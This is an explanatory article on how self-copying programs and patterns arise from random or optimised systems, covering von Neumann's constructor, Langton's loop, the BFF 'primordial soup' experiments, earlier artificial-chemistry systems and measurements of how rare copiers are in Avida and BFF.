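# Self-replication that emerges from optimisation rather than design

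## What self-replication is, and what it means for it to emerge

Self-replication is the process by which something makes copies of itself. Bacteria and computer viruses self-replicate, as do certain molecules, patterns in mathematical grids and short computer programs. In most artificial examples, an engineer or programmer worked out the copying procedure in advance. In a smaller group, researchers let random programs run, or searched through thousands of candidate rules or shapes, and found objects that copied themselves by a method no one had written down. Much of the interest in these cases comes from research on the origin of life, since life began without an engineer to design the copying procedure.

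A self-replicator, or copier, is an object that causes its surroundings to produce another object that can do the same. It acts within a substrate, the fixed rules and machinery of its world, such as a chemistry or a programming language's interpreter. It makes copies from feedstock, such as loose molecules, empty space or another program's memory. If a parent passes its particular features, including changed ones, to its copies, the copier also has heredity.

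A crystal, a computer virus and a bacterium differ on each of these points. A salt crystal in brine grows by adding ions in the pattern already present, and a piece broken off it will seed further growth. Its feedstock is the dissolved salt and its substrate is the physics of bonding, but it has almost no features of its own to pass on, since any other salt crystal would have grown in much the same way. A computer virus is a program that writes its own code into other files. The processor and the operating system carry out nearly all of the copying, and the feedstock is storage space. A changed byte appears in the next copy, provided the changed program still runs. A bacterium builds a second bacterium out of sugars and salts, using machinery that it carries inside itself and also duplicates. Mutations in its DNA pass to its descendants.

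*Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024), a review of 25 years of work, uses "self-replication" for exact copying and "self-reproduction" for copying in which offspring can inherit changes. Many other writers use the two words interchangeably, so it is safer to check whether offspring can inherit changes than to infer it from the term.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

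In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the first general account of how a machine could copy itself. He began with a puzzle. Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves. But a machine that builds another must presumably contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to act on that description, so we would expect the builder to be the more complicated of the two and complexity to fall with each generation. A machine that holds a description of itself also seems to invite an infinite regress, because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on.

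His imaginary machine sits in a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. The machine has three units. The constructor, A, takes an instruction, I, which is a string of parts that works like a marked tape, and builds whatever the instruction describes. The copier, B, duplicates any instruction without carrying it out. The controller, C, has A build the object and then has B duplicate the instruction. Finally, it inserts the duplicate into the new object and detaches the object.

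Let D stand for A + B + C. D does nothing until someone gives it an instruction. Now write the instruction that describes D itself, call it I(D), and insert it. A builds a second D from I(D), B duplicates I(D), and C puts the two together:

D + I(D) → [D + I(D)] + [D + I(D)]

The regress never starts, because I(D) describes only D, a machine with an empty slot for an instruction. B supplies the contents of the slot by copying the tape as a pattern, so it needs no description of the tape. In von Neumann's account, D exists in full before anyone composes I(D), and adding I(D) changes nothing in D.

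So the machine uses one tape both as instructions to carry out and as something to copy. In *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, Taylor and Dorin (2020) compare the scheme to a huge Lego kit that can read, follow and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego. Von Neumann likened the instruction to a gene, five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

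Heredity requires almost nothing more. If the instruction describes D plus another device, F, the machine copies itself and makes an F each time. A random change in the part of the tape that describes F yields a machine that still reproduces but makes a modified device, F′, as do its descendants. A change in the part that describes A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum level of complexity, below which machines can make only simpler machines and above which they can make machines at least as complex as themselves.

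Taylor and Dorin note that the scheme ignores fuel and has no means of repair, and that von Neumann did not address how such a machine might first come about. He worked out a detailed design only for a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells update at the same moment, and each follows the same rule to determine its next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. The machine and its tape need roughly 200,000 cells, and the first implementation, a simplified one, came in 1995.

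A machine can replicate without a separate description of itself. Sayama and Nehaniv point out that von Neumann also considered a machine that builds its copy piece by piece while inspecting its own body. A short program that copies its own bytes one after another into a neighbour's memory is closer to this than to the constructor with its tape.

### Copying done by the substrate

Something can be copied while contributing almost nothing to the copying. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, gave a standard example. Each cell in a grid holds 0 or 1, and its new state is the remainder when the sum of its own state and its four neighbours' states is divided by two. If the grid starts with a single 1, it has five separate 1s two steps later.

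The copying follows from arithmetic. The first cell's influence spreads one move per step (stay, left, right, up or down), so after two steps each cell's state is the number of two-move routes from the first cell to it, modulo two. Routes made of two different moves come in pairs that cancel, such as left-then-up and up-then-left, so only the five routes that repeat a move survive. The same cancellation recurs after 4, 8 and 16 steps, and because the rule adds the contributions of separate cells, it works for any pattern. After 16 steps, a pattern no more than 16 cells across has become five copies of itself. Langton concluded that the "physics" of the grid had reproduced the pattern, without the pattern doing anything.

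Researchers call such copying trivial, and simply counting copies does not exclude it. Edward Moore's 1962 criterion requires only that, for every number N, the grid at some point contains at least N copies of the original pattern. The modulo-two patterns meet this criterion, and a growing crystal meets its physical analogue. Sayama and Nehaniv consider prions, misfolded proteins that cause normal proteins of the same kind to misfold, a borderline case.

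Stricter tests of self-replication differ in what they require. For a time, the usual test was whether a self-reproducer could construct anything described to it, as von Neumann's machine can. Langton objected that no known organism can do this, and that the earliest self-copying molecules surely could not. He required instead that the parent be primarily, though not totally, responsible for making the copy, and that it use its stored information in both of the ways von Neumann described, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. Von Neumann himself required that a self-reproducer be capable of heritable mutation.

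Langton built a small square loop to meet his test. It occupies 86 cells in a grid where each cell can be in one of eight states, and a train of signals circulates around it. At a junction in the loop, each signal splits in two. One copy keeps circulating and the other travels down an arm, where six signals each lengthen the arm by one cell and two more turn it left. Because the loop is square, it stores instructions for only one side and one corner and sends them out four times. The arm closes on itself, signals fill the new loop, and the connection between the two loops dissolves. The whole cycle takes 151 updates, according to *Self-reproduction of the SR loop* (Sayama, 1998). The loop passes Langton's test but fails von Neumann's because it has no capacity for viable inherited change.

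An earlier design by Edgar Codd needed two signals to lengthen an arm by one cell. At that rate, the instructions for building Langton's loop would not have fit inside it. Langton changed the grid's rules so that one signal was enough, so the loop is small partly because of the rules it runs on. Later designers made patterns as small as five cells, and Sayama and Nehaniv find it hard to say that the smallest of these still differ from the trivial cases.

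Triviality is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. In *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, Adams and Lipson (2009) proposed treating self-replication as a continuous quantity instead of a yes-or-no property. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) apply a similar idea to self-copying programs in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. They argue that a program in memory copies its text but not the means of acting on that text. The interpreter supplies those means, and it is part of the laws of the program's world rather than part of the program. In von Neumann's and Langton's grids, the rule is comparatively simple and the pattern itself contains the constructor.

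This is a fair point against reading too much into self-copying programs, but they still differ from dye spreading through water, which is Cotler and colleagues' example of mere spreading. One test is whether a different object in the same place would also be copied. The modulo-two grid copies anything. An interpreter provides an instruction that copies a single byte, but most random programs never use it to copy their whole length, so a program that does contributes something to its own copying.

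### Two kinds of optimiser

An evolutionary algorithm searches by variation and selection. An engineer who wants a good wing, for example, writes a scoring rule called the fitness function, which might be lift divided by drag in a simulation. The computer generates a hundred random shapes, scores them, replaces the worst with slightly altered copies of the best, and repeats the cycle for hundreds of generations. Sayama and Nehaniv list the conditions for Darwinian evolution as heredity, variability, differences in fitness, finite lifetimes and finite resources, all of which are built into the algorithm. The computer copies the descriptions of the wings, whereas organisms have to reproduce themselves, and their fitness is the number of descendants they leave rather than a score someone assigns.

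Gradient descent changes a single object in place, adjusting its numbers to reduce its error, which a formula measures. At each step, the computer works out whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the error, then changes each one slightly in that direction. Suppose a model predicts y as w times x, and the one known case is x = 2, y = 6. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope with respect to w is 4(2w − 6). At w = 1 the slope is −16, so subtracting 0.05 times the slope moves w to 1.8. The next step gives 2.28, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. Engineers train neural networks the same way, but with millions or billions of these numbers, called weights. The error must vary smoothly, so anyone who wants gradient descent to produce something that copies itself must first express failure to copy as a quantity that can shrink gradually.

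### Three routes to a copier

Copying can appear even when no measure of success rewards it, which is called spontaneous emergence. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with short random programs, joined them in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and then split the pairs. They did not score the programs. In many runs, programs appeared that copied themselves over their partners, and these spread.

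In a targeted search, the optimiser's objective is self-replication. Jason Lohn and James Reggia extended Moore's criterion into a measure of success and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for grid rules and patterns that met it. The algorithm found some, and the patterns surprised Lohn and Reggia by moving as they multiplied. They had chosen replication as the goal, so only the way the patterns achieved it was new.

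By-product emergence means that copying appears while selection or training rewards something else. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a population of random programs in which those that correctly compute a given polynomial interact more often. The system itself never copies a program, but over a million rounds, lineages arose that both copied themselves and solved the task, and they came to dominate. Similar populations produce copiers without any reward, so only a comparison of runs with and without the reward could show whether it helped copying emerge.

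Writers often say that self-replication "emerged from optimisation" in all three, but the phrase doesn't make clear who or what was optimising. The unscored population has no optimiser at first. Its programs compete for space and running time, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say, and once copiers exist it is reasonable to call the result natural selection. But natural selection needs heredity, and heredity needs copying, so natural selection cannot explain the first copier.

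The word "emerged" is just as ambiguous. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the engineered replicators of von Neumann and Langton with the replicating structures of Nils Aall Barricelli, which it describes as emergent. Barricelli ran populations of interacting numbers on a Princeton computer in 1953. By Taylor and Dorin's account, he built copying into the update rule from the start. In his first version, the rule placed a copy of any number n in the square n places away. In the next version, it did so only if a suitable "helper" number stood nearby. What emerged was groups of numbers that depended on one another to multiply.

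Later evolution can also obscure a designed origin. Tierra and Avida, two well-known systems of evolving programs, each began with an ancestor that a person had written to copy itself. Its descendants changed, sometimes including how they copied themselves, but neither system produced its first replicator. Langton's loop is a clearer case because the whole loop was designed.

Four questions therefore apply to any claim that a system has come to copy itself:

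1. What passes into the copy?
2. What does the copying, and how much of that work falls to the substrate?
3. What does the copying use up?
4. What, if anything, did the search or the training reward?

Langton's loop copies its whole arrangement of cells, including its instructions. The signals circulating in the loop do the copying, with help from rules that Langton adapted to them. Each copy uses up empty space on the grid. Nothing was rewarded, because Langton wrote the copying procedure himself.

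## How random programs that overwrite one another begin to copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues built a "primordial soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, and did not score them. The computer joins two programs end to end into a 128-byte tape, runs it, then cuts it in the middle and returns both halves to the soup with any changes the run made. The number of programs never changes, so a program can multiply only by overwriting others.

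One round of these meetings is an epoch. The order of the two programs matters, because a run always starts at the first byte of the left-hand one. In most experiments, the computer also changed bytes at random, at a background rate of 0.024%. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write the meetings as chemical reactions. If S is a program that copies itself and F is any other program, which they call food, then

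S + F → S + S

The feedstock is the partner's 64 bytes of memory. As long as S is on the left, it doesn't matter what those bytes contained.

### The ten instructions of BFF

BFF extends Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Brainfuck has eight commands, and its only arithmetic is adding one and subtracting one. It reads input from one stream and writes output to another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replaced both streams with instructions that copy a byte from one place on the tape to another. In BFF, code and data share the same tape, so a running program can overwrite its own instructions as well as its partner's.

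Three markers move along the tape, all starting at the first byte. The instruction pointer marks the byte the interpreter will execute next, and two heads, head0 and head1, mark the bytes the instructions act on.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` | move head0 one place left |
| `>` | move head0 one place right |
| `{` | move head1 one place left |
| `}` | move head1 one place right |
| `-` | subtract one from the byte at head0 |
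| `+` | add one to the byte at head0 |
| `.` | copy the byte at head0 to head1 |
| `,` | copy the byte at head1 to head0 |
| `[` | if the byte at head0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | if the byte at head0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

A pair of brackets makes a loop, which repeats until the pointer reaches the closing bracket while head0 is on a zero. A run ends if a bracket has no partner, or after the pointer has read 8,192 characters.

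Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions. Zero also has a special role because the bracket instructions test for it. The remaining 245 values do nothing when the pointer reaches them, though a program can still use them as data. A random 64-byte program therefore has two or three instructions on average, and most early interactions between programs change very little.

### A program that copies itself, step by step

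Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took one copier from their runs, moved its instructions together and replaced its idle bytes with blanks, none of which altered how it works. With spaces added between the characters, it reads:

```
[ [ { . > ] - ]    (48 blanks)    ] - ] > . { [ [
```

To show the copier running, they joined it to a partner made entirely of zeros. The bytes of the joined tape are numbered 0 to 127, with the copier at 0 to 63 and the partner at 64 to 127. Both heads start at 0.

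The first two brackets test the byte at head0. It is a `[`, which is not zero, so the pointer moves on. Next, `{` moves head1 one place left. The tape behaves as a circle, so one place left of 0 is 127, the far end of the partner. The `.` copies byte 0 to byte 127, and `>` moves head0 on to byte 1. Byte 1 is not zero either, so `]` sends the pointer back to the start of the inner loop. From then on, each pass takes four instructions and copies one byte:

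| Pass | Reads byte | Writes byte | Right-hand end of the partner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 127 | `0 0 0 [` |
| 2 | 1 | 126 | `0 0 [ [` |
| 3 | 2 | 125 | `0 { [ [` |
| 4 | 3 | 124 | `. { [ [` |
| 64 | 63 | 64 | unchanged; all 64 bytes now filled |

The copy is complete after 64 passes, or 258 instructions. Because head0 moves right while head1 moves left, the loop writes the program backwards, but the program is a palindrome, so the copy is identical to the original. The eight characters at the program's right-hand end never run in the parent and only ensure that the reversed copy begins with a working loop. The pointer keeps looping until it reaches the limit on characters, and the heads begin to copy the new program back over the old one, which changes nothing because the two match.

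The outer pair of brackets is needed if head0 lands on a zero. The zero ends the inner loop, as it would any BFF loop. The `-` then subtracts one from the zero, which turns it into 255 because a byte cannot be negative. That byte is no longer zero, so the outer `]` sends the pointer back and the copying resumes.

Copies of the program can inherit its mutations. If a mutation changes one of the blanks, the change appears at the mirror-image position in the copy, then back at its original position in the copy's own copy.

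### Detecting a takeover

Counting identical programs would miss much of the copying. The working part of a copier is usually much shorter than 64 bytes, and a loop that writes itself a few places too far along still makes a working copy, even though the two full programs don't match. Copying may also take more than one interaction. A thorough search would have to follow every fragment of every program, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered computationally intractable.

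They measured the soup as a whole instead, with a quantity they introduced and called high-order entropy. For a string of n bytes it is

high-order entropy = H − K/n

H is the Shannon entropy, the average number of bits per byte that an ideal code would need if it used only the frequency of each byte value. K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, and dividing it by n gives bits per byte. The difference measures the regularity that comes from the arrangement of the bytes rather than from their frequencies.

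Three long strings of letters show why the measure needs both terms. If As and Bs are equally common and randomly ordered, H is 1 bit per letter and no shorter description exists, so K/n is also about 1 and the difference is about zero. If the string repeats AB throughout, H is still 1, but a very short program can print it, so K/n is close to zero and the difference is close to 1. If the string is all As, H and K/n are both about zero, and so is the difference. A random soup and a soup full of zeros therefore both score about zero, while a soup full of copies of one varied program scores well above zero.

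Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead used the size of the soup after compressing it with brotli, an ordinary compression program. Their measure, high-order entropy, jumps when copies take over. In one set of comparisons, they recorded the change as happening when the measure first reached 1.

The measure responds to large numbers of copies, so a copier that appears and soon dies out barely changes it. An increase also doesn't always mean that copiers have taken over. Across 1,000 runs, the measure consistently rose during the first 1,000 epochs and then, on average, fell. A high value also means less than the word "complexity" might suggest. Futurism's *Playing God* quotes an outside comment that complexity, as the team measures it, rises once copiers appear, but that it isn't clear whether it "takes off".

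### The first copier in one run

To find where a takeover began, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues adapted the radioactive tracers that biologists use to follow a substance through an organism. They labelled every byte in the soup with its value and the epoch and position at which it had entered. When an instruction copied a byte, it also copied the label, replacing the overwritten byte's label. The `+` and `-` instructions changed only the value, so a byte's origin remained visible. A mutation created a new label.

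The soup began with about 8.4 million different labels. In a run without a takeover, the number declined slowly and settled near 3 million, where mutations added labels as fast as accidental copying removed them. In a run with a takeover, the number fell abruptly and a few labels came to dominate. The fall coincided with the jump in high-order entropy, which is useful confirmation because counting labels does not depend on a compression program.

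In one run, the researchers traced the dominant labels back to the tape on which the first copier formed. The interaction that produced it happened in epoch 2,354, and the copier was on its tape at epoch 2,355. The researchers could also see which earlier tapes its bytes had come from.

Soon after this first copier appeared, zeros spread through the soup in what the team called a period of "zero-poisoning". They describe the copier as unable to tolerate zeros. The likely reason, based on the instruction set, is that a simple copying loop stops at the first zero it reads and leaves everything beyond that point uncopied. The outer brackets in the palindrome are one way around this problem. A new family of copiers emerged from this period and took over, so the takeover in this run shows up as two separate steps.

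When the first copier appears also depends on how complete the copying must be. In Nautilus' *In the Beginning There Was Computation*, Agüera y Arcas describes an early run on his laptop in which imperfect replicators arose almost at once, but the sharp change to copying whole tapes came only after about 6 million interactions.

### What the comparisons of 1,000 runs showed

A single run cannot show how often copiers arise or where they come from. The first copier might be among the random programs at the start, mutation might create it, or programs might assemble it by overwriting one another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with four sets of 1,000 runs.

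| Starting soup and conditions | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, usual mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random programs, usual mutation | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Random programs plus one working copier | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

The short runs bear on the first source, a copier present from the start. Such a copier would have had time to take over within 128 epochs, but a takeover happened in only three runs. Copiers could still have been present at the start of other runs if a lone copier usually dies out before it can spread. To test this possibility, the palindrome described above was planted in each of 1,000 random soups, and it took over in 22% of them.

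A lone copier is most at risk when it is on the right-hand side, which happens about half the time. The left-hand program runs first and may write over it. Even a partner with no instructions can cause the palindromic copier to be overwritten. The pointer passes through the partner and enters the copier's loop, but both heads are still at the start of the partner, so the loop copies the partner, backwards, over the copier.

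If the planted program is typical, about one copier in five survives to take over. Three takeovers in 1,000 short runs would then mean that roughly 14 of those soups had a copier at or near the start, far too few to account for some 400 takeovers in the long runs. This estimate may be wrong because it assumes that early copiers are as robust as the planted one. If most were much more fragile, more soups would have contained one at the start, but copiers that died early could not have caused the later takeovers.

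Mutation seems to help but isn't necessary. When the team varied its rate, higher rates brought takeovers sooner, but takeovers were about as common with no mutation as at the usual rate. In the last set of runs, the team left out mutation and also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, so no new randomness entered the soup after the start. To their surprise, about half of these runs still ended in a takeover, slightly more than in the ordinary runs.

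Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and interact with one another, not because of random starting programs or random mutation. The team also saw self-copying programs arise in several other languages, but not in SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction.

The comparisons show that copiers can arise in a soup with no score and no mutation. They are weaker evidence of how well interaction finds copiers, because programs that overwrite one another change many bytes, and those changes might simply be another source of random variation. Showing that interaction does better would require comparing it with random changes to programs that never meet. The comparison would have to record the first copier rather than the takeover, since programs that never meet cannot take over a soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026)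 later made this comparison in *BFF*, using a detector that tests programs one at a time.

### Earlier systems in which copiers appeared

The soup is a variant of a "Turing gas" that Walter Fontana described in 1990. Fontana's gas consists of functions written in the lambda calculus, a notation in which functions take other functions as input and give functions as output. When f meets g, the computer applies one to the other and adds the result to the gas:

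f + g → f + g + f(g)

It then removes one of the three to keep the population constant. This rule gives a large advantage to the identity function, i, which returns whatever it receives, so when two of them meet, they produce a third. The whole population often turned into identity functions. The identity function is a nearly trivial copier, since it returns any function it receives, not just itself, and some experiments excluded it by rule.

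Fontana and the biologist Leo Buss developed the idea into a system called AlChemy. *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021), which describes a similar, later system, reports that functions that computed themselves emerged quickly in AlChemy. The system also produced more interesting sets of functions, in which applying any member to any other gave another member. Such a set reproduces as a whole, even if no function in it copies itself. According to *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025), Fontana and Buss found selfish replicators, small cycles of functions that produced one another, and complex ecosystems. They stressed that their self-maintaining organisations arose without natural selection, but the 2021 paper reports that the system reached each level of organisation only after someone intervened from outside.

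Coreworld used machine instructions instead of functions. It was inspired by Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes a circular memory of 3,584 addresses, each holding one of ten kinds of instruction. Up to 220 pointers moved through the memory at once, running instructions only where enough computing resources had built up nearby. MOV copied an instruction to another address, occasionally with an error, and SPL created an additional pointer. In one simulation, after about 100,000 updates, mixtures of MOV and SPL filled more than a third of the memory. The MOVs copied both kinds of instruction, while the SPLs kept supplying pointers to run them.

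These mixtures spread without making exact copies of themselves. Rasmussen and colleagues compared them to a network of chemicals that reproduces its ingredients but not their order. The runs that produced the mixtures began with a hand-written replicator of eight instructions, rather than a purely random memory. The replicator soon broke down under mutation, as did every other hand-written program they tried, but it left behind copying loops that flooded the memory with particular instructions. Rasmussen and colleagues thought a memory with a suitably biased mix of instructions would have had the same effect. Without the planted program, the memory mostly settled into simple loops and trapped pointers. Coreworld is therefore weaker evidence than the BFF soup that copying can arise from scratch, though it showed that a robust, spreading structure could replace a fragile designed one.

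John Koza worked with programs in Lisp, a language in which a program has the form of a tree of nested functions. He began by considering the length of the known replicators. In their patent *Process for problem solving using spontaneously emergent self-replicating and self-improving entities*, Koza and Rice put the chance of generating Langton's loop at random at about one in 10^91, and the chance for Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor at about one in 10^120. Each figure is for one exact design and leaves out all the others that would work equally well. Even so, the figures suggest that a copier that arises spontaneously has to be much simpler than those people had written.

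Koza made simple copiers possible by giving programs powerful operations, including one that searches the population for a matching part of another program and incorporates it, and one that emits a piece of program into the population. Koza (1994), in *Spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and evolutionarily self-improving computer programs*, reports that a "primordial ooze" of elements able only to join on to one another gave rise to programs that reproduced alone or by combining parts of two parents, and that improved through evolution. In Cotler and colleagues' summary, random search found the self-replicating programs, and genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm that works on programs, then developed them further. Koza's system supplies more of the copying machinery than BFF, where a program has to build its copying loop from instructions that each handle a single byte. The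 patented process also admits an emission to the population only if the program that produced it has responded effectively to its inputs, so that version rewards problem-solving from the start and does not show copying emerging without a reward.

Andrew Pargellis's Amoeba, first described in 1996, resembled Tierra but began with random sequences of instructions instead of a hand-written ancestor. A later version had 32 instructions, which Pargellis chose so that a random sequence would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven. Seven were enough because neighbours shared their instruction pointers. Since each member depended on the others, testing programs one at a time would have missed these colonies.

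Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say their soup differs from the 1996 Amoeba because Amoeba's copiers came from the random starting sequences or from mutations of imperfect copiers. The difference is smaller for a later version of Amoeba, in which no program was protected from being overwritten. Greenbaum and Pargellis describe this version in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (2017). They had reason to expect that their changes would make a copier very unlikely to arise from a chance combination of random instructions. Copiers emerged anyway, in stages. Some instructions first became more common than others, then short sequences spread through the memory, and finally some of these sequences combined into a program that could copy itself.

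## How rare self-copying programs are, and whether interaction helps to find them

The more common copiers are among random programs, the less surprising it is when one appears in a soup of them. If one random program in a thousand copied itself, a soup of 131,072 programs would start with more than a hundred copiers. If only one in 10^30 did, chance alone would almost certainly not produce one in any soup people could run. Something in the soup would have to make copiers more likely to form. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed the appearance of copiers to interaction between programs. Testing that idea requires knowing how often chance alone produces a copier.

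### Rarity measured in bits

If one random program in N copies itself, finding one by chance is equivalent to getting log2(N) random bits right. Each bit is like a coin toss that has to land heads, so a one-in-1,024 chance is the same as tossing ten heads in a row, and a one-in-a-million chance is about the same as tossing twenty.

The length of a copier is a poor guide to this number. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, imagine strings of letters that copy themselves only if they contain the word "origins". One seven-letter string in 8 billion qualifies, which is 33 bits. There are vastly more strings of 1,000 letters, but about one in 8 million of them qualifies, or 23 bits, because the word can begin in any of 994 places and the remaining letters can be anything.

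### Counting the copiers in Avida

Avida's designers started its runs with a hand-written ancestor because they assumed that self-copying programs were too rare to find at random, according to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015). The standard ancestor, which is 15 instructions long, seems to support that assumption. Each instruction can be any of 26, so if this were the only self-copying program of its length, a thousand processors that each tested a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

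Adami and LaBar tested a billion random programs of that length and found 58 different self-copiers. They counted a program only if its offspring could also reproduce, because many programs divided once into two programs that could not divide again. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) then tested every possible program of seven and of eight instructions. None of the seven-instruction programs copied itself, but 914 of the 209 billion eight-instruction programs did. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) gives the complete count for nine instructions.

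| Instructions | Programs tested | Copiers | One copier in | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | all 8 billion | 0 | – | – |
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 228 million | 27.8 |
| 9 | all 5.4 trillion | 36,171 | 150 million | 27.2 |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 17 million | 24.0 |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 9.4 million | 23.2 |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 18 million | 24.1 |

Self-copying programs become more common as program length increases, since the essential instructions can sit in more places, but the trend seems to have reversed by 100 instructions. Adami and LaBar suggest that some instructions ruin the copying wherever they occur, and a longer program is more likely to contain one.

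These densities depend on Avida's language as much as on how hard copying is in general. One Avida instruction copies a single instruction and moves on to the next, another allocates memory for the offspring, and a third separates the offspring from its parent. All 914 shortest copiers contain all three. Adami and LaBar point out that copiers would be very easy to find if a single instruction meant "replicate the entire program".

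### A biased supply of instructions

Uniform sampling picks all possible programs with equal probability, even though copiers are unevenly distributed among them. The 914 copiers fall into 41 clusters of close relatives, and four of those clusters contain nearly three-quarters of the copiers. Copiers also use some instructions much more than others.

Adami and LaBar took advantage of this second fact. They measured how often each instruction occurred in their 58 copiers, then generated another billion programs of 15 instructions with the same frequencies. This time they found 14,495 copiers, 250 times as many, so the bias supplied about 8 of the 24 bits. Their formula had predicted a gain of

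26^(15 × (1 − H))

where H is the entropy of the instruction frequencies, scaled so that equal frequencies give 1. H was 0.91, which makes the predicted gain 81. They think the real gain was larger partly because the formula ignores correlations between instructions.

They learned the bias from copiers they already had, so it cannot explain how the first one arose. A bias can also work against copying, since a supply without the dividing instruction would never yield a copier. But Adami and LaBar suggest that a chemistry might shift its own supply, because molecules that help to form other molecules change which building blocks are common. If the change happens to favour copying, copiers might become inevitable.

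Something similar could happen in a soup of programs, because programs that overwrite one another change how often each byte value occurs. Interaction might therefore help to produce self-copying programs by assembling working pieces into larger ones, or only by making instructions more common. In the second case, random programs with the same byte frequencies would be just as likely to copy themselves.

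### The case for assembly

In "Origins", a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas argues that self-copying programs are assembled from smaller pieces. Before a takeover, he writes, short, imperfectly copying pieces of code multiply and combine into larger ones, until one of them copies the whole tape. He considers this far more important than mutation as a source of novelty, and compares it to the origin of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that descend from bacteria engulfed by another cell.

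His evidence includes the takeovers that happened without mutation. He also traced the history of each byte in one run and found that the parts of the first whole-tape copier were modified copies of a shorter, imperfect copier. The trace is good evidence that copiers can arise from smaller copiers. It doesn't show that this process finds them faster than random sampling, because nobody had yet counted how many random programs copy themselves.

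### A detector for single programs

Knierim and colleagues made that count in July 2026. They belong to the same Google team, and Agüera y Arcas is one of them. Their detector takes one program at a time and checks whether it can copy itself repeatedly:

1. Put the program in the left half of a tape and 64 bytes of random noise in the right half, and run the tape.
2. Move whatever is now in the right half to the left, put fresh noise beside it, and run the tape again. Continue until there have been five runs.
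3. Carry out the whole procedure nine times, with different noise each time.
4. In the nine final left halves, count the byte positions where at least three match the original program.
5. In the nine final right halves, count the byte positions where at least three match one another.
6. Take the smaller of the two counts as the score, from 0 to 64. A score of 48 or more makes the program a copier.

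The second step matters most because it discards the parent and makes the copy do the next round of copying. After five runs, the left half holds the fourth generation and the right half holds the fifth. Some copiers write themselves backwards. Their fourth generation is back in the original order, so it can be compared with the original, but their fifth is reversed, so the right halves need only match one another.

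Knierim and colleagues set the threshold at 48 rather than 64 because many copiers leave a few of the partner's idle bytes in place. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary, but any threshold above about 20 gives similar results. The detector misses programs that copy themselves to a different position, and it would also miss groups that can only copy one another. It can also produce false positives. One repetitive program moved itself two places along at every copy, which left 56 of its bytes looking unchanged, but its working part would eventually have wrapped around and broken.

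### The soup against random sampling

In 100 runs of the interacting soup, the first copier appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, and Knierim and colleagues tested both, so finding one copier took about 5 million tests.

They compared this with programs that never interacted. In the simplest comparison, they generated each program from scratch. In others, they kept a population of programs and changed a small fraction of the bytes in every round. They also varied how often each byte value appeared. The table gives the average number of programs tested for each copier found.

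| Source of new bytes | Whole program new | 1 byte in 50 changed | 1 byte in 100 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 200 million | 440 million |
| Frequencies taken from the soup | 1.7 million | 10 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half idle bytes | 450,000 | 2.1 million | 4.1 million |
| The same, with 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 520,000 | 990,000 |

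Uniform sampling of whole programs took 5.8 times as many tests as the soup to find a copier, so interaction does help. One copier in 29 million programs corresponds to 24.8 bits, only slightly more than the 24 bits needed to specify three particular bytes of a 64-byte program.

The second row separates the two ways in which interaction might help. Knierim and colleagues recorded which byte values the soup was writing shortly before a takeover and built random programs with those frequencies. These programs kept any enrichment in instructions but none of the pieces the soup had assembled. The soup still needed 2.9 times as many tests as the random programs. However, copiers may already have been multiplying when the team took these measurements, which would have skewed the frequencies towards the bytes that copiers use.

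Knierim and colleagues used a crude recipe that needed no soup to address the possibility that the soup is still valuable because it discovers good frequencies by itself. They made half of all bytes instructions, and the soup needed 11 times as many tests as this recipe. In the last row, they also made the value 64 more common, because it helps the two heads start exactly 64 places apart, at matching points in the two programs. The soup needed 53 times as many tests as this second recipe. The paper puts this ratio at about 25, which is close to the result of counting the soup's 2.5 million interactions instead of its 5 million programs.

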